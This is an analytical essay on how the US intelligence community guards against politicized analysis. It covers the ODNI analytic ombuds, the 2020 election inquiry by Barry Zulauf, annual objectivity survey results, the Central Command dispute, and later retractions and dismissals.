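A low grade is poor evidence of politicization. An honest analyst with two hours to write about a crisis may describe the sources badly and leave out alternatives, and an analyst who is slanting a paper has an incentive to make it look rigorous.

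Comparing sourcing grades across many reports might reveal the uneven burden of proof that some Central Command analysts described. Someone would first have to decide which conclusions were welcome, and people would argue about that. The comparison would also miss the Karvia paper, because its sourcing looks excellent to anyone who has not seen the earlier images.

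## The analytic ombuds and its 2020 election inquiry

The author's colleagues are the people most likely to know about the images missing from the Karvia paper. One of them may have seen the pictures from earlier Septembers, or heard the director ask for something more alarming. The analytic ombuds exists so that colleagues can report such concerns.

### How a complaint travels

Suppose the colleague works at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Under ICD 203, she has to start there. Every agency head must name a person or office to respond to analysts' concerns about the standards, and analysts outside ODNI must use their own agency's procedures first. She can go to the ODNI ombuds once she has exhausted those procedures, or if she believes that they will not keep her complaint confidential. (ODNI's own analysts go straight to the ombuds.)

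The confidentiality exception depends only on what she believes, but it covers only doubts about confidentiality. She may trust the DIA official to keep her name secret but expect him to do nothing, because the director who wanted an alarming paper is also his boss. Under ODNI's wording, she must still finish the procedure. The directive sets no deadline for it, and the cabinet secretary may have rerouted the tankers by the time she reaches ODNI.

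The ombuds must then handle her complaint like one from an ODNI analyst, and can

- counsel her, for example on whether the omission breaks a standard and how to raise it with the author;
- arbitrate between her and the director, perhaps by proposing a sentence about the earlier Septembers;
- recommend a remedy, such as reissuing the paper with the images;
- open an inquiry, which could mean collecting drafts and emails and interviewing people at several agencies.

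Neither the 2004 Act nor the directive makes the ombuds's decisions binding, so the role is closer to mediation than to arbitration, which is usually binding. If the director rejects the recommendation, the Karvia paper stays in circulation unchanged. The ombuds cannot withdraw the paper, attach a correction or hold up the next one. The ombuds also has no power over assignments, travel or performance reviews, which Barry Zulauf, the ombuds from 2018 to 2021, lists among the ways agencies can influence analysts.

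The ombuds works confidentially so that analysts can speak without fear of reprisal, but confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct, which the directive does not define, or violations of law or ethics. The Act calls for analysis independent of political considerations, so a serious case of politicization could count as a violation of law, and the analyst might lose confidentiality when she most needed it. A careful ombuds would explain this before the analyst described anything. Even when the ombuds keeps a complaint confidential, the director can guess who made it if only three people in the office saw the earlier images.

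### Rank without power

ODNI has given the ombuds some independence. The ombuds must be a senior executive, may hold no other job in ODNI, and is the DNI's principal adviser on objectivity. The ombuds also follows the standards of the International Ombuds Association, a professional body, which are independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Rank matters because much of the job is telling powerful people that they have broken the rules. The directive does not set the same requirements for the officials who hear complaints inside each agency, so they could be junior or could manage analysts themselves.

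The ombuds reports to the deputy DNI for mission integration. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, that deputy also leads the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council, and under ICD 203 runs the grading programme. An ombuds who looks into a slanted council assessment is therefore investigating work that the ombuds's boss oversees. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", which is fair for complaints about ODNI but too harsh for complaints about DIA, whose director has no authority over the ombuds.

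The IC inspector general has a stronger position than the ombuds. According to ODNI's *Organization*, the inspector general can start independent audits, inspections and investigations of any programme within the DNI's responsibility. The inspector general also has protections that the ombuds lacks: Senate confirmation, a legal right of access to agencies' records and staff, and a requirement that the president notify the intelligence committees 30 days before removing the inspector general.

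Few analysts would want an inspector general to settle an argument over one paragraph. The inspector general's report on Central Command came out about two years after the complaints, while an ombuds can call the people involved right away.

Curlee wants Congress to give the ombuds an inspector general's protections and direct access to the oversight committees, and to require advance written notice before an ombuds is removed. These changes would make it harder to suppress a complaint, but the notice requirement would not prevent a removal. In April 2020 President Trump gave Congress the required notice that he was removing the IC's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, and put him on leave immediately.

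The CIA has had an ombudsman for politicization since 1992, when Gates created the post and gave it direct access to the director. Congress seems to have borrowed much of his job description for section 1020. The CIA's ombudsman is closer than the analytic ombuds to the drafts and the people who write them, and CIA analysts can complain within their own agency. But the CIA's ombudsman sees only one agency's side of a dispute and depends on that agency's leaders. These limits mattered in 2020, when some of the accusations concerned CIA managers.

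### What Congress added

Congress has tried to make sure that analysts know how to complain to the ombuds and that the intelligence committees learn about the complaints, but it has not changed the ombuds's powers. Section 6312 of the 2022 defence authorization act required annual training in the standards and a yearly report to Congress on the number and themes of complaints. Section 6306 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) tightened both requirements. The training must now be a separate course, and it must teach analysts how to report bias, politicization and lost objectivity.

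The yearly report must now also list every intelligence product that someone reported to the ODNI ombuds, or to any other official who receives complaints about the standards or reviews compliance with them. This is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because a committee that has a product's title can ask for the paper, its drafts and whatever the ombuds recommended, while one that has only a count of complaints can do little more than ask why the number rose. The DIA colleague's complaint would put the Karvia paper on the list even if the director refused to make any changes to it.

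However, the law does not require the list to include what happened to each complaint. A paper that a director blocked before publication may not count as a product, so the list could miss the worst cases. The list could also expose complainants, because a director who learns that Congress has asked about a paper by four people will have few people to suspect.

### The complaints of 2020

The best-documented public test of this route came before those laws. During 2020, analysts at several agencies complained that leaders were delaying or altering their work on foreign threats to the presidential election. All the analysts who spoke to Zulauf had first asked their managers for help, and almost all said this had not helped. They then went to their agencies' ombudsmen, three of whom went to Zulauf. He had already begun a review when the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to him on 29 October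 to request an independent one.

He replied on 6 January 2021, two months after the election, with the unclassified report ODNI (2021). It opens with his answers to the committee's four questions:

| What the committee asked | Zulauf's answer |
|---|---|
| Did ODNI's published products meet the analytic standards? | Yes, within the scope of the review of finished products |
| Did officials politicize election intelligence or exert undue influence on it, or try to? | Yes, in some cases |
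| Did anyone alter or misapply definitions or tradecraft? | Yes, in some cases |
| Did ODNI follow its standard procedures? | Not in all cases |

### "Influence" and "interference"

Zulauf thought the dispute had largely begun with definitions. In the IC's assessment of the election, published in March 2021, "influence" covers any foreign government's effort to affect an election, and "interference" covers only efforts to tamper with its technical parts, such as voter registration or the count. In 2020, analysts who worked on Russia and analysts who worked on China used these terms, and the confidence levels that went with them, differently. The National Intelligence Council had published a lexicon for Russian activity in June 2017 but had none for China, and few people outside the group working on election threats seemed to know the Russian one existed.

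For example, suppose the Russian and Chinese governments both secretly paid for online attacks on the same candidate. Russia analysts might call this election influence and report it with high confidence. China analysts might treat it as part of Beijing's general effort to shape American opinion and hardly mention the election. A policymaker who read both reports would conclude that only Russia was meddling.

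According to officials who dealt with them, policymakers noticed that the two groups' reports differed in volume, frequency and confidence, although the activities seemed to have very similar potential effects. Policymakers asked hard questions, and IC leaders responded by suggesting changes, some to make the reports consistent and some to make them, as Zulauf put it, "more palatable to customers". He thought some of the changes were probably justified, but leaders did not consistently explain them to analysts, who could easily suspect a political motive.

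Two groups of conscientious analysts can therefore together produce a slant that neither intended. Zulauf treated the unexplained definitions as a breach of the tradecraft standards on sources, uncertainty and clear argument. ICD 203 calls for unambiguous language, but it standardizes terms only for likelihood and leaves each office to decide what counts as interference.

### Delays and edits to the Russia analysis

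Russia analysts believed they had clear and credible evidence of Russian activity. They told Zulauf that managers slowed their work or did not want to take it to customers, who had not received it well. ODNI's leaders told him they wanted to present significant trends rather than every individual item. He concluded that the delays broke at least the rule on timeliness.

Zulauf considered a set of talking points the most egregious case. On 10 March 2020 Bill Evanina, who ran ODNI's counterintelligence centre, delivered them alongside a statement he had not written. He assumed they gave the IC's agreed view because officials had presented them to him that way, but analysts thought they differed substantially from what the IC believed. Zulauf never found anyone who admitted to writing them. His report cites emails showing that the drafters knew of the analysts' concerns and did not fully consider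 them in the final version.

In May the National Intelligence Council published a memorandum on election threats. A wide range of analysts had worked on the early drafts, but the draft that came back from the council's review opened with what the IC did not know. CIA analysts felt that this buried the warning. The council's chair at the time, who had written the new opening, told Zulauf that setting out the gaps was good tradecraft. Richard Grenell, then acting DNI, held the draft for weeks, and Zulauf said that edits made to it appeared politically motivated. The published version differed sharply from what the IC was already telling customers in other reports.

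The chair had a point, since ICD 203 does call for analysts to address critical gaps. But a paragraph about gaps can read the same whether it is an honest caveat or a way to soften a warning. Zulauf could conclude more than a grader could because he had emails that documented the delay and alluded to political repercussions.

For an August assessment, the council's acting chair had staff reuse language from the Annual Threat Assessment, which officials had first drafted early in the year. The language was technically accurate but out of date, because the IC had published newer judgments over the previous six months. John Ratcliffe, by then the DNI, also insisted on adding material about China, although he knew analysts disagreed. They felt the result was an outrageous misrepresentation of their work. Ratcliffe told Zulauf he had based his conclusions on the intelligence he had seen.

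Zulauf thought that a DNI may reach a different conclusion from analysts if the intelligence supports it, but must make clear in public whether a statement is a personal view or the agreed view of the IC. This rule seems right. It would have allowed Ratcliffe to argue that China was the greater threat, as long as he made clear that the view was his own.

### The China analysts and the October memo

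In his most quoted finding, which takes up only a few sentences, Zulauf wrote that China analysts "appeared hesitant" to describe Chinese actions as undue influence or interference. He said they also seemed reluctant to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies and did not want their intelligence used to support those policies. He added that such behaviour would violate the standard on independence from political considerations.

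This is a serious charge, and the public evidence for it is thin. The unclassified report does not give the number of analysts who felt this way or identify any report they withheld. It also describes the differences between the Russia and China reporting as unintentional and attributes them to different sources and working habits. The charge and this explanation could both be true if some analysts were reluctant but their reluctance had little effect on what the IC published. Zulauf offered the committee classified details, which may settle the matter.

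He gave more detail about attempts to suppress a dissent. In October 2020 two national intelligence officers, the council's senior specialists, wrote a memorandum with an alternative view of China's activities. CIA managers pressed the council's acting chair and other officers to withdraw their support for it. Some of them were on loan from the CIA and would have to return there. ODNI and the council published the memorandum anyway.

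In that episode, career managers were trying to suppress a view the administration would have welcomed. The national intelligence officers saw it as politicization from below, and Zulauf concluded that there had been politicization "from above and below". He had some sympathy for the analysts. They remembered how officials had used intelligence to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and he thought some may have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight for it.

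### Clean grades

Zulauf also had ODNI's graders review the election products from January to October 2020 in the usual way. They found no evidence of politicization or loss of objectivity. He was not surprised, because he expected any signs to be in the editing and coordination before the reports were finished.

This is the clearest real example of how grading papers and listening to analysts can lead to different conclusions. Most of the finished papers may still have been sound, since delays and quarrels can badly damage trust without ruining the text. The public report does not contain enough about individual products to tell whether they were.

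The inquiry had limits. Zulauf and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, carried it out. He held sessions with analysts, managers and ODNI leaders, and let some people speak anonymously in return for documents. He did not interview anyone outside the IC, including Grenell and the staff who had left with him, who were no longer within his purview. Unlike the report on Central Command, Zulauf's report has no counts of edits, so readers must largely trust his judgment of how widespread each problem was.

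### Each side's half

The ombuds's report blamed both political leaders and career staff, so each side was likely to cite it selectively. In a letter to Congress dated 7 January 2021, Ratcliffe cited the findings about China analysts, inconsistent definitions and pressure from CIA managers, but left out the findings about his own office. He concluded that China had sought to influence the election.

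Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* also led with the half about China, but it quoted the Russia analysts' complaint further down. The news story that Election Law Blog (2021) excerpted began instead with the Trump administration's politicization of intelligence. DCReport's *Internal Intelligence Community Report Names Grenell and Ratcliffe for 'Politicalization'* opened with the suppression of findings about Russia.

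Some of the coverage also overstated what Zulauf wrote. The Election Law Blog story attributes to his report the unqualified claim that analysis "was delayed, distorted or obstructed". The report presents this as a view widely shared among analysts and relayed by their ombudsmen. The ombudsmen did agree that there was a pattern of delay, but that is a smaller claim than distortion. The third tradecraft standard is meant to prevent this kind of dropped attribution.

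The China half of the inquiry returned to the news in March 2026 in a more lurid form. AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* said analysts had tried to conceal evidence because they did not want "that vulgarian in the Oval Office" to use it. That phrase is not in the unclassified 2021 report and presumably comes from previously unreported comments by Zulauf, which the story also drew on. If analysts did talk like that, the case that some of them had political motives is stronger. But where the report said analysts "appeared reluctant", the AllSides summary said they "sought to conceal", and it did not mention Russia analysts' complaints.

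By then people were using the finding to support claims about China itself. A *Washington Examiner* opinion article, "What our spies cut out of the China file," called on Congress to subpoena every raw report and draft. Curlee writes that in July 2026 the president gave a televised address alleging that China had interfered in 2020, and that the White House declassified raw reports to support the claim. If analysts were reluctant to accuse China, readers should be less confident in their conclusion that it refrained from interfering, but Zulauf's finding is not evidence that China interfered.

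### What changed afterwards

Zulauf and Rapetti presented their findings to Ratcliffe in person and told him that he and other leaders had violated the law and IC directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. By Zulauf's account, Ratcliffe expected criticism from Congress but made sure the report went out unchanged. He also accepted its recommendations. His successor, Avril Haines, told Zulauf that she accepted the findings too.

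Most of Zulauf's recommendations concerned communication and training. He said leaders should give instructions in writing and avoid phrases like "ODNI says to do it this way". They should also tell analysts why they are changing a draft, publish disagreements, and forbid attempts to intimidate dissenters behind the scenes. He recommended that Russia and China analysts spend time in each other's offices so they learn to use the same definitions. He did not recommend correcting any published product or disciplining anyone.

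Later in 2021, Zulauf wrote that ODNI had added lessons on politicization to its introductory course for analysts, was running webinars on alternative analysis, and was developing a seminar for senior officials. These were modest responses to a report that had accused IC leaders of breaking the law. The March 2021 assessment of the election was a more substantial improvement because it defined both disputed terms and included a minority view on China.

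The ombuds's position also changed. In 2020 the other agencies' ombudsmen did not report to Zulauf and cooperated with him by choice. The amendment that put the ODNI ombuds at the head of their network described the post as an independent entity. The ombuds can now issue guidance to the others and set requirements for how they track complaints. But the amendment also made the ombuds report to the deputy for mission integration, so the ombuds could still have to investigate their own superiors.

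The inquiry succeeded largely because of the people and the timing. Zulauf had worked in the IC for 35 years and was willing to lose his job. A Senate committee was waiting for his answer, which would have made it awkward to suppress. The administration had two weeks left in office, so Ratcliffe had less to lose than a DNI in the first year of a term. The DNI dismissed senior analysts in 2025, so a later ombuds would have more reason to fear being fired than Zulauf did.

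### Whether anyone holds the post

ODNI has since shrunk considerably. It had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and planned to keep about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In July 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Acting DNI Bill Pulte had announced a further 30% cut. If that percentage refers to the 1,300, about 900 people remain. Many of those who left were on loan from other agencies and returned to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a hollowing out of the National Intelligence Council, which lost about 20 people.

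The cuts also reached the ombuds's direct superior, Will Ruger, the deputy for mission integration. Pulte forced him out in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026). Jay Clayton became DNI on 3 August, and Trent Maul now holds Ruger's old job. Maul used to run analysis at DIA, so an ombuds handling a complaint about an older DIA paper could be examining work their boss supervised.

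There is no public confirmation that anyone holds the ombuds post today. ODNI's May 2025 organisation chart still included the post, but the chart gives only titles, not names (ODNI, 2025). On 30 November 2026, ODNI's leadership page named the inspector general and the head of the civil liberties office but no ombuds. That is weak evidence of a vacancy, because the page covers only some of ODNI's senior staff. In July 2026, *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) still described the ombudsman in the present tense, as someone who answers to the same leadership that would apply the pressure, but it did not name a holder either.

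On paper, the post exists and reports to Maul. Section 1020 still requires the DNI to fill it, and ICD 203 still refers analysts to the ombuds when their own agencies don't resolve their concerns. ODNI's classified network may well list a name and phone number for the post.

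## What analysts say in the annual objectivity survey

An ombuds learns of a slanted paper only when somebody comes forward. ODNI also runs the Analytic Objectivity and Process Survey (AOPS), a yearly questionnaire that reaches analysts who have never complained. A colleague who knew about the missing Karvia images and kept quiet could still report the omission in the survey. ODNI would know something had gone wrong at that agency, though probably not in which paper.

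### The questionnaire and the lawsuit

The 2022 questionnaire had 36 questions. Respondents first gave their agency or military command, job and years of experience. ODNI then listed the analytic standards and asked whether respondents had "experienced distortion and/or suppression of analysis in violation of ICD 203" in the past year. ODNI asked those who answered yes how often it happened, what form it took, who was responsible, what the motive seemed to be and whether they had sought help. Other questions covered the ombuds, the President's Daily Brief, dealings with other agencies and the treatment of alternatives.

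The main question is broad. A manager who delays a paper until it is useless has broken the timeliness rule, so an analyst could truthfully answer yes about a delay that had nothing to do with politics. In 2022, only 63% of respondents were analysts, while 18% managed analysts, 13% supported them in roles such as editor or data scientist, and 6% did something else. Managers are probably less likely than the analysts they edit to see those edits as distortion.

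The results became public because two legal writers, Scott Anderson and Benjamin Wittes, sued for them. In May 2020 they asked ODNI for the results of the AOPS and of a separate survey on morale. After two months without a reply, they sued in federal court that July, as they explain in *We're Suing to Find Out if the Intelligence Community's Independence is Being Compromised* (2020). ODNI had not released such results for several years, according to *National Security Experts Sue to Obtain Results of Intelligence Community Surveys* (2020), a press release from Protect Democracy, the group that represented the two writers.

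The suit eventually produced agency tables running from 2010 to 2022, but they have large gaps. ODNI released the National Security Agency's table with every figure blacked out. The IC-wide results for 2022 are public only because ODNI printed them beside those of the Office of Naval Intelligence, and it withheld the number of respondents behind the IC-wide percentages.

### What respondents reported in 2022

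Across the IC, 18% of respondents said they had encountered distortion or suppression in the past year. Of these, 6% encountered it daily, 30% weekly or monthly, 38% less often than monthly but more than twice, and 26% only once or twice. About one in 15 of all respondents therefore reported encountering it at least monthly.

These figures sit awkwardly with the view of the former ombuds. Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, wrote that surveys and evaluations showed politicization to be rare. He was writing before the 2022 survey, but the larger difference is that distortion covers more than politicization. Three agencies' tables help to separate them: those of ODNI for the State Department's intelligence bureau, ODNI for naval intelligence and ODNI for the Energy Department's intelligence office. In 2022, 33 people at the three described their most serious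 case:

| Standard mainly broken | People |
|---|---|
| Independence from political consideration | 12 |
| All available sources | 6 |
| Objectivity | 5 |
| Timeliness | 4 |
| Tradecraft | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

If the same share held across the IC, about 6% or 7% of all respondents would have encountered what they regarded as political distortion. This is a rough guess based on three small agencies. Calling such encounters "rare" is defensible, but "uncommon" is safer, because the estimate amounts to about one respondent in 15.

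The same 33 people reported mostly direct interference. Nine said someone had dictated or predetermined the conclusion, and nine said someone had distorted or suppressed judgments, sourcing or statements of uncertainty. Three said someone had discouraged them, without good reason, from writing on a topic, and another three said papers had been delayed, shelved or recalled.

Most respondents were more positive about their own agencies. Across the IC, 87% felt empowered to uphold the standards and 83% said their agency encouraged them to raise concerns. When ODNI asked what would help most, 23% chose training in the standards, 20% chose more consistent and transparent review, and 16% chose leaders' commitment to independent analysis. Only 7% chose making the ombuds better known.

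The survey also has some evidence on the rule about alternatives. At the State Department's bureau in 2022, 71 of 96 people said they routinely considered alternative explanations, but only 14 of those 71 said the results always or frequently appeared in the published product. At naval intelligence it was 65 of 87. The State Department staff who explained the omissions mostly blamed the product's template or a perception that the alternatives weren't relevant. So a paper with no alternatives may come from an analyst who did consider them.

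### The President's Daily Brief

Of those who had dealt with the President's Daily Brief, 64% rated its adherence to the standards satisfactory, 29% mixed and 7% unsatisfactory. ODNI asked those who gave the two lower ratings for the main problem:

| Main problem | Share of those giving a lower rating |
|---|---|
| Pressure to reach consensus, including at the expense of alternatives or dissent | 24% |
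| Distortion or suppression because of considerations about the reader | 15% |
| Pressure to keep the existing analytic line | 10% |
| Limits on sharing information | 10% |
| Too little time | 9% |
| Levels of review | 9% |
| The threshold for publication | 8% |

The remainder gave other reasons. The most common complaint is about pressure to agree. The second is closer to politicization, because the reader is the president or one of a few senior officials. About 5% of everyone who rated the Brief made this second complaint (15% of 36%), which is a small share, but the Brief is the IC's most senior product.

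Satisfaction was lower at the two agencies with full figures, 48% at the State Department's bureau and 49% at naval intelligence. Respondents at both rated the National Intelligence Council much higher, at 78% and 76% respectively. Each naval intelligence rating comes from fewer than 40 people.

### Who asks for help

Of the respondents who had encountered distortion or suppression, 66% sought help with it, which leaves about 6% of all respondents who encountered it and did not seek help.

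The ombuds seems to get only a small part of these requests. In 2022, 63% of respondents knew what their own agency's ombuds did, and 59% knew about the IC-wide one. When ODNI asked those people whether they knew how to make contact, 88% and 78% did. Overall, about 55% of respondents could have reached their agency's ombuds and 46% could have reached the IC's. The first figure matters more because most analysts must start with their own agency. Nearly half of respondents would have had to find out what their agency's ombuds did or how to make contact before they could use the procedure.

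At the three agencies with released figures, 23 people who had sought help in 2022 answered a question about the ombuds, and six of them had gone to one. The other 17 gave various reasons for not going. Two did not know a process existed, two thought others would go, two worried about the rank of the people involved, and one feared retribution.

Those who sought no help were more pessimistic in 2019. Of 14 such people at the three agencies, seven thought nothing would change and three feared retribution. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that publicizing the ombuds would not persuade everyone to seek help, because some analysts know where to go but don't expect it to help.

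Their pessimism had some basis at naval intelligence. Between 2010 and 2019, respondents there gave 124 answers about whether the help they received had solved the problem:

| Did the help solve the problem? | Naval intelligence | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16% | 33% |
| Partly | 36% | 49% |
| No | 48% | 18% |

The State Department column has 94 answers, and the same person may have answered in several years. The help could have come from a manager, an ombuds or anyone else, so these answers don't measure the ombuds's performance specifically. They are still the closest thing to a public measure of whether complaining works. ODNI left the question out in 2022.

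### Change since 2010

The results are hard to compare across years because the question and the answer choices changed. From 2010, ODNI asked whether people believed that anyone had attempted to distort or suppress analysis they were working on. The tables mark a change of wording in 2018. In 2019, ODNI added an answer for people who suspected an attempt but were not sure. In 2021, it switched to the present question, which asks whether people experienced distortion in violation of ICD 203, rather than whether they believed someone had attempted it. The tables have no column for 2020, the year of the election dispute, and it is unclear whether ODNI skipped the survey or only left out the results. The safest comparison is therefore between years from 2010 to 2017.

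| Year | State Department | Naval intelligence | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 2011 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 2012 | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 2013 | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| 2014 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 2015 | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| 2016 | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 2017 | 21% | 10% | 1% |
| 2018 (wording changed) | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| 2019 (new answers) | 8%, plus 4% who suspected it | 12%, plus 5% | 5%, plus 2% |
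| 2020 | no column | no column | no column |
| 2021 (new question) | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| 2022 | 11% | 11% | 14% |

The State Department has the clearest trend. Its rate rose every year from 2010 to 2017, and the number of people reporting an attempt rose from 4 to 27, while the number of respondents grew much less. The rise was well under way before the change of president in January 2017, but the sources and motives people reported shifted that year. Mentions of a government official outside the IC as the source rose from 3 in 2016 to 10 in 2017, and mentions of supporting such an official as the motive rose from 4 to 16. This fits pressure from a new administration, although other agencies show no similar jump. The rate fell in 2018, but the survey's wording changed at the same time, so the fall may not mean that the pressure eased.

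At Energy, 12 people reported an attempt in both 2014 and 2015, but the rate rose from 8% to 13% because only 91 people answered the question in 2015, down from 153. Naval intelligence's 13% in 2016 was four people out of 30. More than 300 people in that office had answered in 2010.

ODNI's tables also have a margin of error for each question. It appears to come from the usual formula for a random sample of *n* people from a workforce of *N*:

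margin = (0.98 ÷ √*n*) × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

For naval intelligence in 2022, the formula gives a margin of error of 8.7 percentage points, based on 113 answers to the main question and a workforce of 1,007. In several years, Energy had more respondents than the 128 people listed as its workforce. This puts a negative number under the formula's second square root, so the table shows an error code instead of a margin. ODNI probably used one year's headcount for every year.

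A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the respondents are a random sample. People who choose to answer may have more grievances than their colleagues, or less fear. At naval intelligence, 12 people answered yes in 2022. If none of the people who didn't answer had met distortion, the true rate was about 1%, and if all of them had, it was 90%. At the State Department, where nearly half the bureau answered the question, the corresponding extremes are 5% and 59%. Neither extreme is believable, but the printed margins don't narrow the range. The Coast Guard's intelligence centre had 28 respondents from a workforce of 220 in 2022, according to ODNI, so its percentages mean very little.

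ODNI has also changed the survey's questions and answer options in ways that affect what it can learn. In 2019, half of the 12 State Department staff who identified a source for their most serious case named a US official outside the IC. ODNI still offered that answer in 2021 but removed it in 2022, so an analyst under pressure from the White House would have had to choose "other". The 2022 form still asked whether support for a policy agenda was a motive. In 2021, after the election dispute, ODNI added questions about whether people had worked on election security, domestic extremism or border security, which could have shown where pressure was concentrated, but it dropped them a year later.

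### Central Command in 2015

The survey had its greatest public effect in the dispute over Central Command's reporting on the Islamic State. ODNI ran the survey there from August to October 2015. Of the analysts who responded, 40% said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year, according to the Joint Task Force report quoted by HSToday, a homeland security news site. The rates at the three agencies in the table above were between 11% and 16% that year. The Daily Beast's *40% of CENTCOM Intel Pros Warn* (2016) reported that Devin Nunes, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, raised the 40% figure with senior officials in February 2016.

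Only 36% of Central Command respondents were confident that their mid-level and senior managers were not deliberately distorting or suppressing their analysis. The average for the other eight military commands was 72%, according to the Reuters story *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts felt superiors distorted findings*.

The Intercept, describing the RAND study of trust in intelligence, reports a higher figure, saying that over 65% of respondents believed their analysis was suppressed or distorted because of editorial disagreement, politicization or a clash with existing analytic lines. This can't be the share of all respondents who reported an attempt, since that was 40%. The list of causes suggests a follow-up question put only to people who had already reported an attempt. If so, the 65% amounts to about 26% of all respondents (0.65 × 0.40). It could instead be a loose reading of the trust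 question, in which 64% did not express confidence, but that group would include people who were unsure. It is unconfirmed which respondents the 65% covers, so 40% is the better figure for how many reported an attempt.

The Washington Times (2017) also misreported the inspector general's results when it wrote that about half of Central Command's analysts believed commanders had deliberately distorted their reports. The inspector general's figure was almost half of the analysts who gave investigators an opinion, and it covered skewing of any kind.

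The DoD inspector general's office (DoD OIG) later told Congress that it had not substantiated the claim that anyone falsified intelligence, and had not found that senior leaders suppressed or delayed products. But it did find a "troubling and widespread perception" among analysts that intelligence was distorted. According to Air University's *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders*, only a few witnesses called assessments false, and none of them identified a specific product with untrue facts or analysis. Courthouse News reported that the office made 29 recommendations, including better feedback and communication.

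The inspector general's comparison of drafts could not rule out the omissions and uneven demands for proof that analysts described, so it does not show that the survey raised a false alarm. A rate of 40% also pointed to a failure of management, even if nobody meant to deceive, because analysts who get no explanation for an edit have to guess at the motive. The survey seems to have been useful for identifying a command in trouble but not for establishing whether its leaders had acted in bad faith.

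The inspector general's investigation was already under way when the survey began, so the survey did not prompt it, and analysts who knew about the investigation may have been more willing to report problems or quicker to see them. An annual survey works as a warning only if someone is required to respond to a bad result, and Anderson and Wittes note that the Joint Task Force later criticised ODNI and other supervisory offices for failing to pursue corrective action.

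### The survey since 2025

Section 6305 of the December 2025 law made the survey compulsory, so a DNI can no longer lawfully skip a year to avoid embarrassing answers. Analysts still don't have to respond, and many probably won't.

The 2025 results are not public, but Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has read them. In a November 2026 interview with Reuters, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, he said the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. He said there was "absolutely" evidence that analysts hesitated to write on subjects they thought might be controversial. His committee plans to investigate self-censorship and what he called retaliatory firings, and he is trying to declassify other internal reporting.

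Unlike most commentators, Himes has seen the evidence, but he gave no percentages and is about to run an investigation that he needs to justify. Readers could easily check his account against the earlier surveys if ODNI released the 2025 rate, the number of respondents and the exact question.

The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity conducts a separate, voluntary annual survey, which apparently had similar results. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 report in The Atlantic that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had "gone up significantly" since President Trump returned to office. The Atlantic relied on several unnamed people familiar with the results and did not know how many employees had responded.

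Respondents objected in particular to then-DNI Tulsi Gabbard's decision to revoke the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials, according to Raw Story's summary of the same report, *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). They also cited a wider climate in which the president misrepresented intelligence in public. Analysts can be alarmed by both even if no one has interfered with their own work, so a rise in concern is weaker evidence of politicization than a rise in reported distortion would be. However, some respondents said they felt pressed to reach preferred conclusions.

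Self-censorship is especially hard to detect with the AOPS's main question. If an analyst avoids a subject, there is no draft for a manager to distort, and the analyst may truthfully answer no. John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst whom The Intercept quotes from the RAND study, described something similar under President Obama. Superiors told analysts to avoid particular terms that might provoke criticism of the administration's policy, and analysts left out issues that might displease their superiors. He called this "politicization by omission". A question such as "Did you decide against writing something because of how leaders might react?" would come closer to detecting self-censorship.

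Fear can also keep people from answering. The 2022 form began by asking for agency, job and length of service, which together could nearly identify someone in a small office. Only four managers of analysts at the Coast Guard's intelligence centre took part that year. After the dismissals of 2025, an analyst may reasonably decide that answering "yes" is too risky, and those who were fired or resigned no longer receive the form. If the reported rate falls in the next few years, Congress will need to know how many people stopped answering before it can treat the fall as an improvement.

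## The standards as a ground for retracting reports and removing analysts

The 2004 Act and ICD 203 put the DNI and the agency heads in charge of enforcing the standards. In 2025 and 2026 those leaders used the language of the standards against analysts and products they considered biased. The DNI dismissed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council after an assessment of Venezuela. The CIA re-examined a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, and later withdrew or revised 19 older products. Outsiders can check some of these decisions much better than others:

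| Decision | Standard invoked | Who judged | Career reviewers | Reasoning made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals at the council, May 2025 | Independence from politics, without detail | The DNI | None known | Brief statements |
| Review of the 2016 assessment, June 2025 | Independence and several tradecraft standards | The CIA's analysis directorate | Yes | An eight-page memo |
| Withdrawal or revision of 19 products, February 2026 | Independence and tradecraft, without detail | A presidential advisory board, then the CIA's deputy director | Unclear | A press release and three of the products |

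Nothing public indicates that an ombuds, at ODNI or at the CIA, took part in any of the three.

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

The council finished its first assessment of the gang's ties to Venezuela's government in late February 2025. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to the gang, a policy that was open to legal challenge unless Venezuela's government was directing the gang. Five days later The New York Times reported that the agencies saw no such link, and the next day the Justice Department opened a criminal leak investigation. Emily Harding's CSIS paper *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* compiles this timeline from press reports.

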